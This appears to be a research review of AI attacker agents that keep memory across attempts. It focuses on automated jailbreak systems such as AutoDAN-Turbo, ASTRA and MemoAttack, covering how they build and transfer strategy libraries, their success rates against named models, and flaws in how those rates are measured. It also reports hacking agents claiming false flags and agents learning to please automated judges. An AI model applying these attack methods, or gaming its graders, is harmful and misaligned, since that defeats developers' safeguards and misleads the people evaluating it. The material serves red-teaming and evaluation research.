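# Attacker agents that accumulate memory and improve over time

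## How an AI agent can improve without retraining

Attacker agents are AI systems that try to get past the safeguards of other systems. Some write jailbreaks, which are messages intended to make a chatbot produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Others look for security flaws in computers and networks. Researchers often build them for red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. Some of these agents keep records of earlier attempts and consult them in later ones, so the same underlying model might do better on its hundredth attack than on its first. A defence that is tested once against an agent with no such records, and then left unchanged, might therefore fail against an agent that has them.

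In this field, an agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as a command or a message, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to propose the next action. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) treats a system as more agentic the more complex its surroundings are, the less supervision it needs and the more the model itself decides what happens next. An episode is one complete attempt at one task, from a fresh start to success or cut-off. The scaffold, which some researchers call the harness, is everything around the model that shapes its work (prompts, tools, memory, control code).

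### Three places to keep experience

A language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, are fixed after training. During an episode, the model can use everything it has read so far, but that text is normally lost when the episode ends. Experience can carry over to later episodes only if it changes something that persists.

An agent can improve through changes to its weights, its scaffold or its stored text. Developers can change the weights by training the model further on its own successful attempts, but this is slow and costly. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that retraining after every session would be prohibitively expensive, and that training on a handful of recent sessions tends to erode a model's general abilities. A program, often using a language model to write the changes, can revise the scaffold by editing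 the agent's standing instructions or its control code. Stored text, or persistent memory, consists of records that remain after an episode ends and that the agent can read in later ones. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) uses four categories instead: changes to the model, its context, its tools and its architecture.

Stored text is technically part of the scaffold, but it is worth treating separately because a rewritten instruction applies to every later task, whereas a stored note can stay unused until a task calls for it. In practice, notes can still affect tasks they don't fit. Chen and colleagues gave an agent 50 tasks in which users left out necessary details and the agent had to ask for them, then 50 in which users gave every detail and needless questions counted against the agent. A method that rewrote the agent's instructions raised success on the first kind of task by 15.5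 percentage points, but only 2.5 points of that gain remained after the second block. A method that stored and retrieved notes gained 12.5 points, of which 4.5 remained. The two kinds of request looked so alike that similarity search retrieved the wrong notes.

### One cycle of learning from stored text

Suppose an agent is solving box-pushing puzzles, in which it must push every box onto a marked square and cannot pull. In its first episode, it pushes a box into a corner, cannot get it out and runs out of moves. A checker scores the attempt as a failure. In a reflection step, a model then reviews the attempt and writes down what to change, perhaps "do not push a box into a corner unless the corner is a target". The program stores this note with a short description of the puzzle. When the agent meets a similar puzzle, the program searches its stored notes and adds this one to the agent's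 prompt before the first move. The note changes the agent's behavior without changing its weights.

Each of these steps can go wrong. The checker may pass a failed attempt. The reflection may identify the wrong move as the mistake, or present a lesson that holds only for that one layout ("push the left box first") as a general rule. Retrieval can also return too many notes. In *ReasoningBank* (2025), an agent working on simulated shopping websites succeeded on 39.0% of tasks without memory and 49.7% with one retrieved note, but only 44.4% with four.

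Even an accurate record can do harm if it keeps the agent using a poor approach. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a study of agents doing AI research and development, describes both benefits and harms of memory. After the experimenters erased its memory, an agent working on a sorting problem went straight back to a method it had already tried and found slow. In other cases, memory preserved a mistaken judgement from earlier in the run, or kept the agent on a decent approach when a fresh start would have led to a better one.

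### Reflexion and Voyager

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) is one of two systems from that year that established much of the approach. It combines a model that acts, an evaluator that scores the attempt and a model that writes a reflection on it. In one household simulation, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It found the mug first, then went to another desk and failed. Its reflection recorded where the lamp was and advised going there first, and the second attempt succeeded. Over repeated trials, the agent completed 130 of 134 such tasks, with memory limited to the last three reflections. A version that restarted after failure without reflecting stopped improving after six or seven trials. On WebShop, a simulated online store, reflection gave no significant advantage, and Shinn and colleagues stopped the experiment after four trials.

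Reflexion used its notes to retry the same task, while *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent that plays Minecraft, carried knowledge across tasks. For each goal, GPT-4 wrote a short program, ran it, read the errors and revised it. Once another instance of GPT-4 judged the goal complete, the system saved the program in a library with a description of what it did. For each new goal, it fetched the five closest matches so that later programs could build on earlier ones. Without the library, the agent's discoveries levelled off in the later stages.

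The more informative test put Voyager in a new world with four unfamiliar tasks and ran each task three times. Voyager succeeded in all 12 runs with its library and in 11 without it, because the model and the rest of the scaffold were usually enough on their own. The library mainly made the agent faster, with tasks taking an average of 18 to 21 rounds of prompting instead of 26 to 36. Stored experience can also be transferred between agents. A different agent, AutoGPT, succeeded in none of its 12 runs without Voyager's library and in four of 12 with it.

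### Why attack tasks suit this kind of learning, and why they may not

An agent can learn from its own attempts only if it knows which ones worked. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that hacking suits this kind of learning unusually well. An intruder usually knows at once when they have gained access or extracted a secret, and the money at stake can justify many attempts. Success is even easier to recognise in capture-the-flag tasks, the security exercises on which researchers test most hacking agents, because the solver has to recover a hidden string called the flag.

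An agent learns less from failure than from success. A refused login does not reveal how close the guess was, and an agent probing an unfamiliar system from outside sees very little of what its actions did. Agents also sometimes mistake failure for success. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, ran 13 open-source hacking systems on common tasks and found that eight of them reported a false flag at least once, for instance by mistaking a similar-looking string for the real one. An outside checker catches this in an exercise, but there may be no such checker in a real intrusion, and the agent could then record a failed approach in its memory as one that worked.

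Real targets also react to attacks. Wei and colleagues distinguish environments that an attacker can reset, such as a program copied to its own machine, from those that keep the effects of earlier actions, such as a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords. If the target locks or raises an alarm, the attacker may get only one proper attempt, so it can't learn much by retrying and depends more on what it brings from elsewhere.

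With jailbreaking, the difficulty is deciding whether a chatbot's answer amounts to the forbidden help, and researchers usually leave this to another language model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how this judge's errors distort results. Suppose half of the attacks succeed, and the judge marks 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures as successful. The measured success rate is then 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 60%. A judge with the same overall accuracy but a different mix of errors can give 46%. An agent that learns from such a judge may partly be learning what the judge gets wrong.

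### Telling learning from retrying

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of test requests or tasks on which the attack succeeds within its budget. The budget matters a lot because an attack that may try each request 50 times needs only one successful try for that request to count as a success.

A related measure, pass@k, makes the number of tries explicit. It is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. Run n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the successes, c. Then

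pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. With ten attempts and two successes, for example, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain none, so pass@3 is about 53%. Averaging over tasks gives the score for a benchmark. In the same work, a model that solved 28.8% of programming problems with one sample solved 70.2% when it could produce 100 samples per problem.

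No learning took place between those samples, and none was needed. If an agent has a fixed 10% chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance that 16 attempts all fail is 0.9 to the power of 16, or about 19%, so the agent succeeds at least once about 81% of the time. An experimenter who gave it a notebook, let it try 16 times and compared the result with a single attempt would see a rise from 10% to 81% and might well attribute the increase to the notebook.

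The experimenter has to run the retries to know how much improvement to subtract for them, because the effect of retrying depends on how difficulty is spread across the tasks. An agent with a 10% chance on every task would solve about 81% of them within 16 attempts. If it instead had a 20% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest, its average would still be 10%, but it would solve only about 49%.

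Published comparisons have often not accounted for the number of attempts each method gets. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported 89% success for one jailbreak method and 31% for a rival. The first method could draw on 392 responses per request, and the second on only one. In their own test, they sampled 50 answers to each request from Llama 2, an older model, without changing the wording, and succeeded on 83% of requests. Comparisons of agents outside security have had the same problem. Kapoor and colleagues found that Reflexion and two other elaborate systems had no significant accuracy advantage on programming problems over a baseline that tried again up to five times, with a little more randomness each time, and that Reflexion cost over 50% more than this baseline.

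Any claim that an attacker has learned should therefore be tested by comparing attempts that use memory with the same number of fresh attempts. Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *VRL-Bench*, did this for three existing memory methods, using three low-cost models on two sets of web tasks. Every method shared the same first attempt and had six attempts in total. Each existing method beat plain retrying in some of the six combinations of model and task set and lost to it in others. On WebShop, where Reflexion had originally failed to help, it raised one model's success rate from 39% to 55% but lowered another's from 50% to 46%. The researchers' own method came out ahead in all six combinations, though for one model the margins were within the noise.

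Bai and colleagues also repeated Reflexion's original tests with a newer model. In 2023, retrying without memory had fixed none of the trivia questions that the agent first got wrong. This time it raised success from 36% to 50%, compared with 49% with reflection. On the household tasks, the agent solved 76.1% within six attempts with reflection and 74.6% without it. Memory can change which tasks an agent solves even when it barely changes the total: reflection solved 15 household tasks that plain retrying missed, but missed 13 that plain retrying solved.

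Even with the same number of attempts, an agent that learns uses more computation than one that doesn't, because it also writes and reads notes. Comparing how many tasks each solves can also miss a real but modest improvement, because several attempts will often solve a task without any learning. Success per attempt is a useful second measure, since retrying cannot raise it. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for 87 command-line tasks. The basic agent solved 30 tasks in a single attempt, 51 in four attempts without learning, and 53 in four attempts with learning in between. On the 56 tasks for which the agent had written itself a new skill (a file of instructions to load when needed), success per attempt rose from 17.4% to 21.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. On one task, the agent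 succeeded in 7 of 16 runs with its starting memory and 15 of 16 with what it had learned.

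## Jailbreak agents that keep a library of strategies

Most early tools for automated jailbreaking, including PAIR and TAP, started afresh with every request. In PAIR, a 2023 method, one language model writes a message, reads the target's reply and rewrites the message until it works or the attempts run out. TAP, a related method, explores several lines of rewriting at once. Later systems added a strategy library, a searchable store that describes general approaches and records how well each one worked.

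### How AutoDAN-Turbo builds and uses its library

*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind. An attacker model writes a message asking for forbidden content, and a scorer model rates the target's reply from 1 to 10 by how fully it complies. When one attempt scores higher than another at the same request, a summarising model compares the two, then names the strategy that seems to have made the difference and defines it in one sentence. The program saves this entry with the size of the improvement. On later attempts, it searches for strategies that raised the score after similar replies from the target and gives the attacker the ones with the largest gains. If it finds only strategies that barely helped, it prompts the attacker to try something else.

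In this design, a strategy is by definition something that raised the scorer's rating, so the library can be only as good as the scorer. Liu, Li and colleagues describe the library as built from scratch, although the summarising model's instructions included about 40 ready-made labels for persuasion techniques.

The main experiment used HarmBench, a widely used set of 400 harmful requests for comparing jailbreaks. After a warm-up on 50 requests from elsewhere, the system worked through the 400 requests five times, adding to its library as it went. The researchers then froze the library and ran the system on the same 400 requests, with up to 150 attempts at each. Across eight target models, it succeeded on an average of 57.7% of requests. The next best method, which draws on eight strategies written by people, succeeded on 33.1%. A version of the system with a much smaller attacking model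 did nearly as well, at 56.4%.

Success rates varied widely around the average. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 88.5% of requests against a 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, but in a broader comparison it managed only 14.5% against Claude 1, 3.0% against Claude 2 and 1.6% against Claude 2.1. Asking Claude 2.1 for the forbidden content without a jailbreak worked 2.0% of the time, while one small open model in the same comparison complied with 61.3% of the requests when asked outright. These results are for models that developers have long since replaced.

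Testing a system on the requests it practised on would normally be a serious flaw, because its library might contain little more than solutions to those requests. Liu, Li and colleagues checked for this by running the system on harmful requests from other datasets, and its success rate fell by less than 4%. Most of the library therefore seems general enough to reuse, at least on requests of the same broad kind.

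It is harder to say how much of AutoDAN-Turbo's lead over other methods came from its library. Liu, Li and colleagues gave several other methods the same number of attempts during the learning stage, which is an appropriate control. Against Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, AutoDAN-Turbo had succeeded on 11.3% of requests after 10 attempts per request, and the best other method on 10.6%. After 25 attempts the figures were 46.0% and 24.4%, and after 125 they were 63.8% and still 24.4%. A growing library would produce this pattern. But the researchers also set the models to give their single most likely answer each time, which removes much of the randomness that makes plain retrying useful, and this may be part of the reason the other methods stopped improving. It would also be more informative to compare AutoDAN-Turbo with a version of itself that has an empty library than with other methods.

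With a finished library, the system needed an average of 6.7 queries to the target for each success, compared with about 52 for PAIR and TAP. The 6.7 average excludes failed attempts and the learning stage, which took 50,000 queries per target. An attacker therefore uses fewer queries overall only by reusing the library many times or getting it from someone else.

### Moving a library to other models

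Defenders have good reason to care whether a library works on models it was not made for, because an attacker could then practise on a freely available model before attacking a commercial one. Liu, Li and colleagues tested this with a library of 21 strategies that their system had learned on Llama 2 7B, a small open model. They gave the library to seven attacker models and ran each against seven targets, first with the library frozen and then with the system free to add to it.

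The frozen library remained effective. With Gemma 7B, a small Google model, as the attacker, success ranged from 33.0% to 62.8% depending on the target, at most ten points below the same attacker's results in the main experiment. Letting the library grow then added little. The largest gain in any of the 49 combinations was 4.9 points, from 40.0% to 44.9%. When Llama 2 7B was the attacker, it found no new strategies on any target, and its results changed by at most 0.3 points.

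The choice of attacker mattered much more than the extra entries. Using the same 21 frozen strategies against Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B had a success rate of 39.2% and Llama 3 70B had one of 57.0%. This suggests that a library soon provides most of its benefit, and that further improvement comes mainly from giving it to a more capable model. An important limitation is that the test compared a frozen library with a growing one but never with an empty one, so it doesn't show how well these attackers would have done without any strategies.

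Results from a later system, JailExpert, support the same conclusion (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2025, *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants*). JailExpert stores records of individual attacks, each with a running count of successes and failures. It starts with 163 to 328 successful attacks per target, produced by four existing methods. None of the 110 test requests were used to build this initial stock. JailExpert succeeded on an average of 90% of the test requests across seven models, compared with 73% for AutoDAN-Turbo, though the two tied at 76% on GPT-4.

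JailExpert also did well when it had no records of attacks on its target. Against Llama 2 13B, it succeeded on 99% of requests using records from GPT-4 Turbo and on 91% using records from Llama 2 13B itself. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, it succeeded on 89% with borrowed records and 96% with the model's own. As with AutoDAN-Turbo, continued learning contributed less than the initial records. Turning off updates to the records made a noticeable difference when the agent was allowed few queries, but less of a difference as the limit rose.

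The head-to-head result does not cleanly compare the two kinds of memory, because JailExpert began with attacks that had already worked, many of them based on human-designed templates, whereas AutoDAN-Turbo had to find its own. The targets were also the same generation of models, with Gemini 1.5 Pro among the newest.

### ASTRA and the value of remembering failures

AutoDAN-Turbo saves only what raised a score, whereas *ASTRA* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that writes an entry after every attempt, including failures. A judge model scores each reply from 1 to 10, and the program files the entry accordingly as effective, promising or ineffective. An effective entry describes what worked, a promising one also describes what held the attempt back, and an ineffective one explains what to avoid. For each new request, the agent retrieves entries of all three kinds from similar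 requests.

ASTRA starts with an empty library and fills it while working through the 400 HarmBench requests, so it doesn't practise on a request before the test. It could make at most ten queries per request. Its success rate averaged 80.6% across eight target models, compared with 60.0% for the next best method, and ranged from 36.0% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 98.5% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. On Llama 3 8B, ReNeLLM succeeded on 68.0% of requests and ASTRA on 54.5%.

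These eight targets date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. Liu, Chen and colleagues later tested three models from late 2025 and got similar results: 92.0% on GPT-5.1, 90.5% on Gemini 3 Flash and 96.3% on Qwen3-Max. They did not test a newer Claude model, so these results don't show whether Claude, the hardest target in the main test, has become harder or easier to attack.

The most useful part of the work is a set of ablations, in which the researchers removed one component at a time and reran the system on five of the targets. The version without retrieval is close to the control that AutoDAN-Turbo lacked. It used the same attacker model, had the same ten queries and, according to the published procedure, could still see its earlier tries at the current request, but it couldn't read anything from previous requests. The table gives the percentage of requests on which each version succeeded.

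| Target | Full system | Without stored failures | Without stored successes | Without retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 54.5 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 89.3 | 80.0 | 77.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.8 | 86.3 | 79.0 | 60.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 81.0 | 72.3 | 60.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.0 | 33.0 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| Average | 71.9 | 65.4 | 58.6 | 48.5 |

Persistent memory therefore raised the success rate by about 23 points on average, far too large a gain to be chance with 400 requests per target. Without it, the system kept about two thirds of its full success rate. Stored successes contributed roughly twice as much as stored failures, as one would expect if a refusal carries less information than a success. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, removing the failures lowered the success rate by only three points, which could easily be noise.

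Summarising earlier attempts as strategies also helped, since the agent's average fell to 61.7% when it read the raw logs instead. Replacing the ten-point score with pass or fail lowered the average about as much, to 62.1%, because near misses and flat refusals then both counted as fails.

Success rates differed more between target models than between the versions of the attacker with and without memory. The full system succeeded on 36.0% of requests against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a lower rate than the version without memory achieved against any of the other four models. The quality of the target's safeguards may therefore matter more than whether the attacker has memory.

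ASTRA's library also worked for other attackers. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, used a finished library written by the larger GLM-4.5 and succeeded more often on all five targets than GLM-4.5 did without one. On GPT-4o, it reached 86.0%, against 60.8% for the larger model. This comparison probably overstates the benefit, because the library came from HarmBench, the same benchmark that produced the GLM-4.5 figures, so the small model may have had notes about the requests it faced. When a frozen library was used on 50 requests from another dataset, results changed by no more than six points in either direction, but again there was no run with an empty library for comparison.

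Two of ASTRA's reported figures overstate its efficiency. Liu, Chen and colleagues report an average of 2.4 queries, but this counts only the requests on which the attack succeeded. If each failure counts as the full ten queries, the average rises to about 3.7, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet it rises from 4.4 to about 8. The agent also processes a lot of text between queries. The researchers estimate that it used 31,890 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) per success, only 8% fewer than PAIR's 34,684, and their estimate assumes that failed requests took no more queries than successful ones. ASTRA's lower query count would matter to an attacker worried about being noticed or banned, but it would save little on computing costs.

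ASTRA's published comparisons also leave out AutoDAN-Turbo, its most obvious predecessor. JailExpert had already used AutoDAN-Turbo as a baseline, and MemoAttack, a later agent, did too. ASTRA's 20-point lead is over methods that keep no strategy library.

### Learning to please the judge

All of these results depend on automated judges, and the choice of judge can change a result greatly. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) graded the same jailbreak method with three small language models, using the same grading instructions, and the reported success rate ranged from 6% to 88%. Larger judges may well agree more closely. In one typical mistake, a model was asked for an advertisement encouraging children to eat laundry detergent and instead wrote a warning about the dangers. A common grading method that looks only for stock phrases of refusal counted this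 as a successful jailbreak.

An agent with a memory can repeat such errors, because it saves the approach behind each false success and reuses it. Over hundreds of requests, it could get steadily better at drawing out replies that the judge marks as successes, without a matching rise in harmful help. Its learning curve would look the same as that of an agent that was becoming more dangerous.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) calls this judge hacking and distinguishes an explicit form, in which the judge's verdicts guide the attack, from an implicit form, which can arise unintentionally from many attempts alone. If a judge wrongly passes 5% of failed attempts and its errors are independent, an attack that fails ten times has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of being marked successful at least once.

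*A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four specialised judges with 6,642 human labels and found them, on average, only slightly better than chance. One of the four was the HarmBench classifier, which graded AutoDAN-Turbo's attacks. The result understates the judges' overall accuracy, because people labelled only replies that another automated judge had already marked as harmful. This excluded the plain refusals that make up most of a typical attack's output, which judges usually get right. Still, the finding means that judges are least reliable on the replies that decide whether an attack counts as a success.

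AutoDAN-Turbo used one model to score its attacks and guide them, and a different one to grade the results. This gives some protection against inflated results, because a reply has to fool both models. Liu, Li and colleagues also checked the scorer against five people on 42 cases and found strong agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). But the people chose from a short list of scores that included the model's own, and they had its scoring instructions in front of them, which would tend to raise agreement. A second grader, which rates the quality of the forbidden help from 0 to 1, gave AutoDAN-Turbo an average of 0.25, against 0.13 for the next best method. AutoDAN-Turbo ranks first under both graders, but 0.25 looks much less alarming than the first grader's 57.7%.

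ASTRA has no such separation. GPT-4o scored every attempt, its scores determined which entries went into the library, and it then judged whether the attack had succeeded. Another jailbreak agent, *ATTCK-R* (2026), uses a single judge in the same two roles, and the paper notes that the judge's reliability affects both the attack and the validity of the results. In a test on 300 conversations labelled by people, the best of three candidate judges had an F1 score of 86%, and the other two scored 66% and 62%. F1 combines how many real violations a judge catches with how often its alarms are right.

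Liu, Chen and colleagues checked their judge by showing two other models 200 of the replies that GPT-4o had marked as successes. The two models confirmed 92.5% and 94.0% of them. Applying the lower rate to the headline result would reduce it from 80.6% to about 75%, which is still high. But no people took part in the check, and one of the two models, Llama Guard 3, was among the judges that did badly in the audit. The check may also have missed errors that automated judges have in common.

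In another test, they attacked GPT-4o with a weaker model, Qwen3-8B, as the guide and kept GPT-4o as the final grader. Success fell from 93.8% to 76.3%. Liu, Chen and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, because the weaker version still did far better than PAIR's 38.8%. The 17.5-point drop may have occurred because the weaker judge gave poorer guidance, so the agent learned less. Alternatively, the original agent may have partly learned what GPT-4o specifically grades as a success, and lost that advantage when a different model guided it. Human grading of the replies from both versions could show which explanation is right.

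## A jailbreak agent measured over 400 requests in a row

AutoDAN-Turbo adds strategies to its library but never removes them, so the library can get worse as well as better. A strategy that succeeded once by luck may look as good as a reliable one, and strategies that no longer work remain in the library. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking*, present MemoAttack, an agent that tests its stored strategies and retires the weak ones. They also ran it on 400 requests in a row to see whether it kept improving as it gained experience.

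### Why storing everything can backfire

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied the problem in ordinary agents, including one that answered questions about health records and one that planned a car's path. Agents that stored every attempt succeeded less often than agents whose memory never changed, with success falling from 16.9% to 13.0% on health records and from 40.5% to 32.5% on driving. When the agents stored only attempts that matched the known correct answer, success rose to 38.9% on health records and 50.9% on driving. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, including its mistakes. The agent could then store the repeated mistake as another example.

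A correct note can also become outdated. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a puzzle game in which the action that brings two markers together reverses from one level to the next. In all three runs with the model Opus 5, the agent assumed the old direction still applied in a level where it had reversed. In one run, it corrected the direction, then wrongly applied the correction to the next level before changing it back. Jailbreak strategies can similarly become outdated when a developer retrains a model or adds a filter.

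### Entries on probation

Each entry in MemoAttack's memory is a named approach with a description, some examples and a record of its results. A new entry starts on probation. The program promotes it to active use if it makes progress and rejects it if it doesn't. The program retires an active entry whose results decline, and the agent then tries it only occasionally. The program can restore a retired entry that starts working again, and it eventually deletes those that keep failing.

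At each step, the agent reuses an entry, adapts one or invents a new one. It chooses entries by Thompson sampling, a standard statistical method for balancing proven options against untested ones. For each entry, the program works out a range of plausible success rates from past results and draws one at random. It then favours the entries with the highest draws. One success in one try is compatible with almost any true rate, so the draws for such an entry vary widely. The most-used entry in the published log had succeeded in 48 of 73 uses, so its draws stay close to 66%. New entries therefore get some chances, but a single lucky success doesn't keep them in use for long.

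The log covers 232 requests, during which the program promoted 80 entries, rejected 354 and retired 42. These account for all 476 status changes in the log, so no retired entry came back. The targets stayed the same throughout the experiments, so no strategy could become outdated through a change in the defence. The results therefore show how well MemoAttack removes weak entries, but give very little evidence of how it would handle outdated ones.

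### Results and the cost of removing memory

The requests came from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. The targets were Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.1 and Qwen3.5, three open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) from the 2026 generation. MemoAttack first filled its memory using 100 requests, then tried 150 new ones, with at most 80 attempts at each. Each new version of the message counts as an attempt, even if the system discards it before sending.

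MemoAttack succeeded on 95.3% of requests against Kimi, 96.7% against MiniMax and 93.3% against Qwen3.5. The next-best method against Kimi and MiniMax was GAP, which lets earlier attempts influence later ones and succeeded on 84.7% and 86.7% of requests. Against Qwen3.5, it was AutoDAN-Turbo, with 81.3%. MemoAttack's overall lead was 10 to 12 points, but its lead within 20 attempts was much larger. By then it had succeeded on 90.0% to 96.7% of requests, depending on the target, compared with 62.0% to 70.7% for the next-best method.

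Zhang, Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the system and reran it on the same 150 requests against Qwen3.5. In the last column, a failed request counts as 80 attempts.

| Version | Success within 20 attempts (%) | Success within 80 attempts (%) | Average attempts per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 90.0 | 93.3 | 16.6 |
| No new or adapted entries | 50.0 | 86.0 | 28.0 |
| No testing and retirement of entries | 38.7 | 82.0 | 31.8 |
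| Entries chosen at random | 25.3 | 78.7 | 37.5 |
| No memory | 20.7 | 72.0 | 40.7 |

Removing memory lowered the success rate by 21 points with the full budget of attempts and by 69 points with a quarter of it. An agent without memory can find many of the same successes by searching if it has enough attempts, so the benefit of memory depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker can make. Memory also helped little without a good way of choosing from it. With random selection, the agent succeeded on only ten more requests out of 150 than it did with no memory, a difference that could be due to chance.

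The paper's significance tests treat the 150 requests as independent, but when an agent has memory, luck on early requests affects its later results. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, measured this effect by running web-browsing agents three times under identical conditions. Adding memory increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. On one set of 180 tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs grew from 4.4 to 7.8 points. The jailbreak agent's 21-point drop without memory is probably too large to be due to chance in a single run, but its 11-point drop without testing and retirement is less certain.

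### The learning curve

MemoAttack worked through 400 requests in a row against Qwen3.5, updating its memory as it went. The average number of attempts per request fell from 19.74 over the first 50 requests to 10.92 over the last 50, a drop of 45%. At those rates, 1,000 attempts would cover about 51 requests early in the run and about 92 by the end, though some of those requests would still end in failure.

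The published running totals also give the average for successive parts of the run.

| Requests | Average attempts per request |
|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | 19.7 |
| 51 to 100 | 17.3 |
| 101 to 200 | 16.1 |
| 201 to 400 | 11.0 |

The agent averaged 11.0 attempts per request over the second half and 10.9 over the last 50 requests, so there is little sign that it was still improving near the end. Much of the benefit also came before the curve begins. The version without memory averaged 40.7 attempts per request on the main test, about 21 more than MemoAttack needed on its first 50 requests here. Over the other 350 requests, MemoAttack's average fell by only about nine more attempts.

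The curve falls both when the agent fails on fewer requests and when it solves requests in fewer attempts. Each failure can use up all 80 attempts, and in the main test on Qwen3.5, ten failures accounted for about a third of all attempts. Going from three failures in a block of 50 requests to none would lower the average by about four attempts, nearly half of the total drop, even if the agent became no quicker at the requests it could already solve.

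Filling the memory before the run reportedly took 1,145 attempts. Memory saved about 24 attempts per request in the main test, so the savings would make up for those attempts after about 48 requests. The reported figure looks low, though. The start-up phase works without the managed memory until it reaches 50 successes, which would take about 2,800 attempts at the no-memory version's rate. The total may leave out failed requests, or the few examples of earlier successes that the agent could see during start-up may have helped it. Even if start-up took 2,800 attempts, the savings would make up for them within about 120 requests.

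### Other explanations for the curve

The paper does not report testing an agent without memory, or one whose memory stopped changing after start-up, on the same 400 requests. Without such a control, we can't rule out that something other than accumulated experience could have caused part of the decline.

An easier second half is unlikely to explain most of MemoAttack's improvement over the run. Task order can affect results: Ye and colleagues found that the success rate of an agent with no memory fell from around 75% to below 40% over a standard set of web tasks, because the harder tasks came later. But MemoAttack's requests were in random order, so only chance could have put the easier ones at the end. The main test gives a rough idea of how much requests vary. Its successes averaged 12 attempts and its failures counted as 80, which implies a standard deviation of at least 17 attempts per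 request. With 200 requests in each half of the run, chance would typically shift the difference between the two averages by about two attempts. The actual difference was 6.3.

Task order can also affect what an agent learns. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the web tasks, a 1.5-point gain from memory became a 4.5-point loss. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) reversed the order of five learning tasks and found that a different self-improving method performed best. MemoAttack's curve comes from one order of requests, so another order might have produced a steeper or flatter curve.

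Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *RedCodeAgent*, ran the missing control with a different attacker, which tries to get coding agents to write and run harmful code. They ran the attacker on 810 test cases in one shuffled order, with and without memory. Against one coding agent, it succeeded on 70.3% of cases with memory and 61.2% without. Against another, it succeeded on 77.8% with memory and 68.0% without. Running the cases one type at a time, without sharing memory between types, changed the results by only about two points. This is good evidence that memory helped, although the paper reports overall success and not whether the benefit grew during the run.

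Similar requests are a more serious problem. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that over 45% of AdvBench's requests are nearly identical to another one, and that by a looser standard of similarity only about 11% are unique. If every request had exactly one near-copy among the 520, and MemoAttack saw all 100 start-up requests, the chance that it had already seen the copy would be about 19% at the first test request and 96% at the 400th. The attempt count could then fall steadily even if the agent had learned only to repeat what worked on almost the same request. MemoAttack stores general approaches, but it also shows the attacking model past examples that resemble the current request, so it could exploit these copies directly. Memory would still be helping, but it would help an attacker with more varied aims less.

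The paper also describes a pool of 300 requests for testing but reports a run of 400. AdvBench has enough unused requests to supply the other 100, but the paper doesn't say where they came from. If they were repeats, they might have made the results at the end of the run look better than they should. Any effect was probably small, since requests 201 to 350 already averaged about 11 attempts.

As with ASTRA, a single judge model both guided the attack and graded it, so the curve may partly show the agent learning what the judge scores highly. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human ratings of harmfulness stayed roughly flat as attacks went through more rounds of optimisation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues checked their judge better than most, by having three outside experts score 100 replies without seeing the judge's scores. On a ten-point scale, the judge's score was within one point of the experts'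 average for 92 of the replies. The experts usually gave the higher score, which suggests that the judge was slightly strict. But only a score of ten counts as a success, and the sample contained only ten replies with that score. All 100 replies came from Kimi, whereas the learning curve comes from Qwen3.5. Having people compare successes from the beginning and end of the long run would directly test whether the agent was learning what the judge scores highly.

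The curve may also be specific to the target model. In the log, more than half of the credited successes (169 of 294) trace back to one original entry and its variants. If Qwen3.5 is particularly vulnerable to that approach, the agent may mostly have learned to use it sooner, and the curve could look quite different on a model without that weakness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did not test whether memory from one target helps against another, ran no experiments with defences, and left out leading proprietary models because of the cost.

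### Misleading experience in RedEvoAgent

*RedEvoAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different way in which attack records can mislead. An attacker may try several tools before one works. If it credits all of them, a tool it uses often will appear in many successful records even if it contributed nothing. The agent then uses that tool more often, so it appears in still more of them. RedEvoAgent credits only the last tool used before a success. It also condenses its experience into one short guidance document, and accepts a revision only if it improves results on a separate set of validation requests.

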